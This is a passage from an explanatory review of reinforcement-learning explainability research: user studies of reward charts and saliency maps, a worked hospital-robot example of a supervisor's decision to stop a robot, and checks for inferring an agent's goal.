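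Participants scored highest, at 53.0%, with videos of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. They scored 34.9% with a graph and written summary of the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps, 28.7% with a description of its next action, and 22.5% with saliency maps. The study did not test component bars, so it provides only indirect evidence about reward decomposition charts.

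Of the explanations tested, the reward summaries are the most similar to a chart. Participants identified the agent whose goal was to die in 50.5% of cases, because it was the only one that expected negative rewards. For the other three goals, their average accuracy was only about 30%, though the summaries often contained enough information to do better. An agent rewarded for surviving should expect nearly the same reward at every step, while one rewarded for eating ghosts should expect occasional rewards with gaps between them. Participants had read what each goal was, but their main difficulty was connecting it with the pattern of rewards, rather than ambiguity in the numbers.

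Component bars would probably have made this test much easier because their labels alone could reveal the goal. If an agent earned rewards only for dots, people could identify its goal from a bar marked "dots" without reading the numbers.

When participants saw descriptions of the agent's next action, which contain little information about its goal, they chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers, although it was correct in only 100, and chose "lose a life" in just 86. They were right about the surviving agent 46.5% of the time, but Towers and colleagues suspect that people simply preferred to believe that an agent wanted to survive or eat dots. People who see an ambiguous chart might also assume the goal that seems most sensible.

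Saliency maps misled people more consistently. For every one of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong.

### How confident were people when they were wrong?

After each answer, participants in the Ms. Pac-Man study rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Combining the published figures for "confident" and "very confident" gives the following results:

| Explanation | All answers, correct | Confident answers, out of 400 | Confident answers, correct |
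|---|---|---|---|
| Videos of similar play | 53.0% | 271 | 57% |
| Summary of expected rewards | 34.9% | 180 | 37% |
| Description of next action | 28.7% | 220 | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 188 | 24% |

Across all four explanations, participants were confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers and wrong in about 62% of those. Confidence was somewhat informative with the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. With descriptions of the next action, "very confident" answers were right only 21% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

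Participants were no better at judging the explanations themselves. They rated descriptions of the next action an average of 3.50 out of 5 for understanding, almost the same as the 3.56 for videos, although they were 24 percentage points less accurate with the descriptions. Towers and colleagues conclude that self-reported ratings can't establish whether an explanation works.

Towers (2025) reports in his thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, where this study first appeared, that users preferred his explanations of the future in both surveys. The ratings in the Ms. Pac-Man study support this for the videos, which came first for confidence, ease and understanding. The reward summaries, which are numerical forecasts of reward, came last for all three despite being the second most accurate, so the preference doesn't extend to them.

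The studies with reward bars found a similar gap between people's impressions and their performance. Amitai and colleagues found that adding the contrasting videos to the bars raised accuracy by 15 to 19 percentage points but didn't significantly change confidence. When participants ranked the three explanations, 53% put the combination last, although they had answered best with it. Septon and colleagues also found no difference in confidence between their Highway conditions. These results show that people who lack important information don't feel less sure, but they don't show that the bars make people overconfident.

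### Did the agent act for its task or for safety?

A question about motive is narrower than one about priorities because it concerns a single action. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) asked about motive after showing people two values for an agent's action: the expected task reward and the future risk of breaking a safety rule. The agent had to cross a simulated space to a goal without hitting obstacles, while an attacker sometimes forced it into bad moves. Some agents had a safety mechanism that could take over.

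Each of the 270 participants saw the two values at risky moments, a graph summarising the agent's whole policy, or a graph with the values added. They answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why it had chosen an action and whether it would reach its goal safely. The possible reasons for an action included getting to the goal, avoiding danger and responding to an attack.

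| Explanation | Agents without a safety mechanism | Agents with a safety mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Task and risk values | 48% | 69% |
| Graph of the policy | 60% | 74% |
| Graph with both values | 60% | 77% |

These scores combine all three questions, so we can't tell how well participants judged motives. The combined graph also had an advantage on the question about motives. Where one policy handled the task and another handled safety, the graph labelled each action with the policy that had usually chosen it, so participants could read the motive from the label.

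Participants also had to pick the safer of two agents, one with a safety mechanism and one without. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Of those who saw only the two values, 93% chose correctly for one mechanism and 40% for another. This suggests that the same type of explanation can help a lot with one agent and not at all with another.

### Which sense of "goal" did each study test?

The results look less contradictory once we separate the questions that participants answered:

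| Study | What participants had to identify | Could they already see or know the destination? |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | General strategy and the next target | Yes, each action named its target |
| Septon and colleagues, Highway | Priorities | The road had no destination |
| Septon and colleagues, Pacman | Priorities, partly judged from Q-values | No, but nobody asked about it |
| Amitai and colleagues | Priorities | The road had no destination |
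| Towers and colleagues | Training reward, from four options | No, but nobody asked about it |
| Shefin and colleagues | Motive for an action, among other things | Yes, the task had one fixed goal |

Reward bars did best on questions about priorities, as one would expect from a chart of rewards by type. Summaries of expected reward that didn't label rewards by type did poorly on a question about the training reward. These findings are compatible because people were given different information and asked different questions. They don't establish how well people would answer a question about the subgoal.

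None of these studies showed participants a chart that fitted two subgoals and asked them where the agent was going. A researcher could test this with robots A and B at the hospital junction by showing people the robots' shared chart, asking which corridor the robot will take, and letting them answer "can't tell". If both robots appeared equally often, nobody could expect to score more than 50% by picking a corridor, so the researcher would learn little from their accuracy. It would be more useful to measure how many people picked a corridor anyway and how sure they were.

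A second group would answer without a chart. If people with the chart picked a corridor more often or more confidently than this group, the chart would be misleading them into thinking they knew where the robot was going. The Ms. Pac-Man results make this plausible, but participants in that study had to choose one of four goals, so we don't know how many would have said they couldn't tell.

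## What can a user safely conclude from one chart?

A user can't tell from the chart alone where the hospital robot is going, but the chart does support other conclusions. How much a user can conclude depends on what they know besides the bars.

### Claims about the choice itself

Suppose the bars are accurate for the policy that the robot follows, and the user knows which rewards the designers count under each name. At the junction, going forward beats docking by 10 points on delivery and loses 2 points each on energy and collisions. The chart then supports these claims:

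- The robot expects 6 points more from going forward than from docking.
- Delivery is the only component that favours going forward.
- The delivery advantage outweighs both disadvantages on its own.
- If that advantage fell below 4 and the other bars stayed the same, the robot would dock.

The last claim also requires that the robot take the action with the highest total, as a drQ agent does. All four claims are about the expected rewards of two actions in one state, and a user can make them without knowing anything about the building.

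### Claims that need more than the chart

Other conclusions are sound only if the user can add facts from elsewhere:

| Claim | What the user also has to know |
|---|---|
| The robot is going to the north ward | Only the north ward gives a delivery reward, and a bar of 10 can only mean one certain delivery |
| The robot is taking the shorter of two routes | The length of both routes, and that only moving costs energy |
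| The robot expects no collisions | The bar is exactly 0, and "collision" contains no positive rewards |
| The robot would make the same trade elsewhere | The reward for one delivery, the penalty for one collision, and that the robot still pursues both elsewhere |

Users can sometimes identify the robot's destination by assuming that it acts optimally, but this inference relies mostly on the map. If the south ward were five moves away instead of three, the robot that earns 10 at either ward would get 10 − 3 − 2 = 5 by going north and 10 − 5 − 2 = 3 by going south. A user with the map and the reward function would therefore know where an optimal robot will go before seeing any bars, and the energy bar would only help check the assumption of optimality. If the wards are equally far away, optimality doesn't rule out either of them.

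A user can't conclude from the chart alone where the robot is going, whether it needs the keycard it collects on the way or just happens to receive one, or what it would do in a building unlike those it trained in. Knowing the reward function doesn't help with the last question, because the network may have learned to predict a delivery reward from a blue sign.

### A supervisor and a closed ward

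The north ward has closed because of an infection, and a robot at the junction is about to go forward. A supervisor can stop it. Half of the robots that leave this junction go north, so before looking at the chart the supervisor should put the probability of north at 50%. Bayes' rule gives the probability afterwards:

P(north | chart) = P(chart | north) P(north) / [P(chart | north) P(north) + P(chart | south) P(south)].

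The chart changes the 50% probability that the robot is going north only if robots going to one destination produce it more often than robots going to the other. For example, building work might lengthen some trips to the south ward, so that 90% of robots going north have an energy bar of −3 but only 30% of robots going south do. If the chart shows a bar of −3, the probability that the robot is going north then rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%.

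The supervisor also has to weigh the two possible mistakes. Suppose a needless stop costs 1 and failing to stop a robot that is going north costs 10. If p is the probability of north, stopping has an expected cost of 1 − p and letting the robot go has an expected cost of 10p:

| Probability of north | Expected cost of stopping | Expected cost of letting it go |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 1/11 (about 9%) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
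| 50% | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 7.50 |

Stopping is the better choice whenever p is above 1/11, so with even odds and an uninformative chart, the supervisor should stop the robot. Letting it continue would be justified only if a robot going south were more than ten times as likely to produce the chart as one that isn't.

A supervisor who reads the chart as "heading south" will let the robot go. Over 100 such trips, about 50 robots would reach the closed ward, for a total loss of 500, while stopping every robot would mean a loss of about 50. Misreading the chart as "heading north" does no harm here because the supervisor would stop the robot, which happens to be the right decision. If each needless stop meant a loss of 20, perhaps because the robots carried urgent blood samples, stopping would be right only if the robot had more than a two-thirds chance of heading to the closed ward,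 and this misreading would do harm.

A chart can be useful when the starting probability is close to the threshold. If only 5% of robots went north, an uninformative chart would leave the supervisor's probability at 5%, below the 1/11 threshold, and the robot should go on. A chart three times as likely to come from a robot going north as from one that wasn't would raise the probability to about 14%, which is high enough to justify stopping the robot.

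### Repairing the wrong component

Developers can make a similar mistake when they look for the cause of a fault. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, plan to break agents deliberately and measure how well different explanations help repair them. One of their test environments is a small grid with large treasures worth 10 and small ones worth 1. One planned fault lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.3, so the agent undervalues distant rewards. Another clips rewards during training, so large and small treasures look alike to the agent.

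Suppose a small treasure is one move away, a large one is three moves away, and taking either ends the episode. If clipping limits every reward to 1, the bars for heading to each treasure are:

| Agent | Small treasure | Large treasure |
|---|---|---|
| Working properly | 1.00 | 9.80 |
| Discount factor of 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Clipped rewards | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Both faulty agents take the small treasure, and their charts are almost the same. A developer might correctly notice that the bar for the large treasure is too short and raise its reward from 10 to 12. This change doesn't affect the agent with clipped rewards. It seems to fix the other agent, whose bar rises to 1.08, but a large treasure five moves away would still have a bar of only about 0.1.

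Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one explanation method will make repairs worse for at least one fault. They expect this when a method confidently reports a real symptom that isn't the cause. Their paper describes the benchmark's design but has no results yet, so the prediction is untested.

MacGlashan and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot that, early in training, stood still and expected almost no reward for moving forward. The penalty for falling had much more influence on its actions at that stage than the forward reward did, and the researchers suspected that the penalty was discouraging exploration. Instead of increasing the forward reward, which might seem the obvious repair, they reduced the penalty's weight to 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1. The robot then made significantly more progress early in training. They found the cause by following how the predictions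 and influences changed during training, which a single chart could not have shown.

### Approving an agent because of a short bar

An auditor can't conclude that a robot is safe from a collision bar of −0.2 alone. If the penalty for a collision is 20, the bar means a 1% risk per trip, or five collisions a day in a hospital with 500 such trips a day. If the penalty is 2, the risk is 10%, or 50 collisions a day. The bar could also be small because the robot hasn't learned about collisions yet, and it covers only one state.

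An agent can perform well overall and still make unsound predictions. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) examined an agent that won 80% to 90% of the time in a strategy game where each side attacks the other's bases. The agent chose its moves by predicting how the game might continue. In one game it lost, 26,540 of its 103,520 predictions had a particular enemy base regaining health, which the rules make impossible. These errors were in predictions of future states rather than component values, but an auditor who looked only at the win rate would have missed them.

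### Trusting an agent beyond the chart

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues point out in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* that a user deciding whether to rely on an agent needs to know when it fails. One sensible chart can't show this. A nurse who sees a short, accurate collision bar in a robot's chart for an empty corridor has learned little about how the robot behaves in a crowded one. Users can also trust an agent too little, as people might have with the tank that seemed paranoid about attacking its friends.

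Studying an explanation for longer may not help much. In the Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues, most confident answers were wrong, and participants' total time was only weakly correlated with their accuracy (r = 0.325). The study didn't include component charts, but a user can't find the corridor in a chart that doesn't show it, however long they look.

### Which checks can narrow down the goal?

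A user who needs to know more can test the possible readings of a chart. Checking the numbers first makes sense because some later checks rely on them.

1. **Compare predicted and actual returns for each component.** This can rule out inaccurate values and values for the wrong policy. MacGlashan and colleagues debugged their lander this way. One trip is not enough, because robot A's collision reward on any trip is either 0 or −20, never the predicted −2. The average over 100 trips would typically be off by about 0.6, and over 400 trips by about 0.3. If the bar stood for a 1% risk of a 200-point penalty, the typical error after 400 trips would still be about 1, so rare and serious harms are the hardest to verify. Robots A and B would both pass this check.

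A user can detect some errors without any trips. Lam and colleagues let users write rules that an agent's predictions should obey, such as limits on a value or the requirement that troops can't appear without a building to produce them. For a reward chart, a rule might require the delivery bar for docking to be 0 when the robot has no parcel. The rules need checking too, because 16 of the 126 rules that seven graduate students wrote for the strategy game were based on wrong assumptions about it.

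2. **Use differences instead of raw bars.** This rules out explanations based on an amount that is the same for every action, such as a potential that the designers added. Robots A and B have the same differences, so it can't tell them apart either.

3. **Change one fact in the state and recompute the chart.** This can rule out a claim about what the values depend on. If the robot's state records which wards are open, marking the north ward as closed should reduce robot A's delivery bar for going forward from 10 to 0 and leave robot B's at 10. However, the new chart describes what the robot would do after the change. A robot that earns 10 at either ward would still have a bar of 10, whether it had been going north or south, because it could now go south. The network also needs to have learned what a closed ward means.

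*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) recommends a similar test for saliency maps. A user first states a falsifiable claim linking something in the game to the highlighted area and to the agent's behaviour, then changes the game and checks whether the expected pattern appears. Lam and colleagues use symmetry to do this, swapping the two lanes of their game and checking that the agent's predictions swap too.

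4. **Follow the charts over successive states.** This can rule out a destination once the routes separate. Juozapaitis and colleagues built an interface that lets users step through a recorded run and compare any two actions at each state. MacGlashan and colleagues plotted the influence of each component while a two-legged robot crossed rough ground. Forward progress mattered most except at two points, where the robot nearly fell into a pit and where it met an obstacle it couldn't pass. A chart from either point alone could suggest a robot that cared mainly about not falling.

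The supervisor could use this check by waiting until the robot reaches the fork, where the charts for robots A and B differ. If the robot is equally likely to be A or B, stopping it at the junction has an expected loss of 0.5. If a fraction f of stop commands at the fork come too late, waiting has an expected loss of 0.5 × f × 10 = 5f. Waiting is better if fewer than one command in ten comes too late.

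5. **Simulate the future.** This can make a destination very unlikely, provided the simulator matches the building and the agent. If the robot's route varies by chance and the probability of north is 1/11 or more, 32 independent runs would all go south less than 5% of the time.

6. **Test the agent where the possible goals call for different actions.** This can rule out any goal that predicts the wrong action, including goals that fit every training situation. Someone could put a blue sign on a broom cupboard and see whether the robot tries to deliver there. A robot that ignores the cupboard isn't simply following blue signs, but it might still be following some other feature that the wards share.

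Several of these checks are unavailable to a supervisor who has a few seconds to decide:

| Check | Can it tell robots A and B apart? | Is it available while the robot waits at the junction? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted and actual returns | No | Only from records of earlier trips |
| Differences | No | Yes |
| Changing one fact | Yes, if the state records closures | Only on a copy of the state, with access to the network |
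| Successive charts | Yes, at the fork | No, the robot has to move first |
| Simulation | Yes | Only if an accurate simulator is ready |
| Test with different actions | Yes, if the test separates the wards | No, someone has to do it beforehand |

Editing a copy of the state is harmless, but editing the robot's working memory could change what it does. The researchers in the arena experiment considered such an edit acceptable for an illustration but not for a system in operation. If the supervisor has no other check ready, the decision depends on how often robots go north and how serious each mistake would be.

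### Does checking help people find faults?

There is some evidence that a structured review process helps people find an agent's faults. Khanna and colleagues study After-Action Review for AI, a process for assessing agents that make a series of decisions. It adapts a review method that some military organizations use for people. In studies of the process, participants who followed it found significantly more of an agent's faults than participants who didn't, and a significantly larger share of the faults they reported were real.

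Rachum and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a Space Invaders agent that couldn't see the position of its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified this flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they saw how the game would have to change for the agent to act differently. The experiment resembles the check in which a user changes one fact, but it used pictures instead of reward bars.

In another cited study, users could repeatedly query an agent's behaviour. Their first guesses were correct less often than those of people who had watched a fixed set of clips. The interactive tool had an advantage only after users had tested their guesses several times.

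Rachum and colleagues plan to include reward decomposition among the first methods they test in their benchmark. A language model will act as the developer and try to repair an agent, using the charts as often as it likes within a fixed budget. Its score will be the share of lost performance it recovers. For example, if a working agent earns 100 points, raising a broken one from 20 to 60 would score 0.5. The researchers will compare this score with the same model's score when it has no explanation. This would measure whether charts help with repairs, but not whether they help a supervisor predict where an agent is going.
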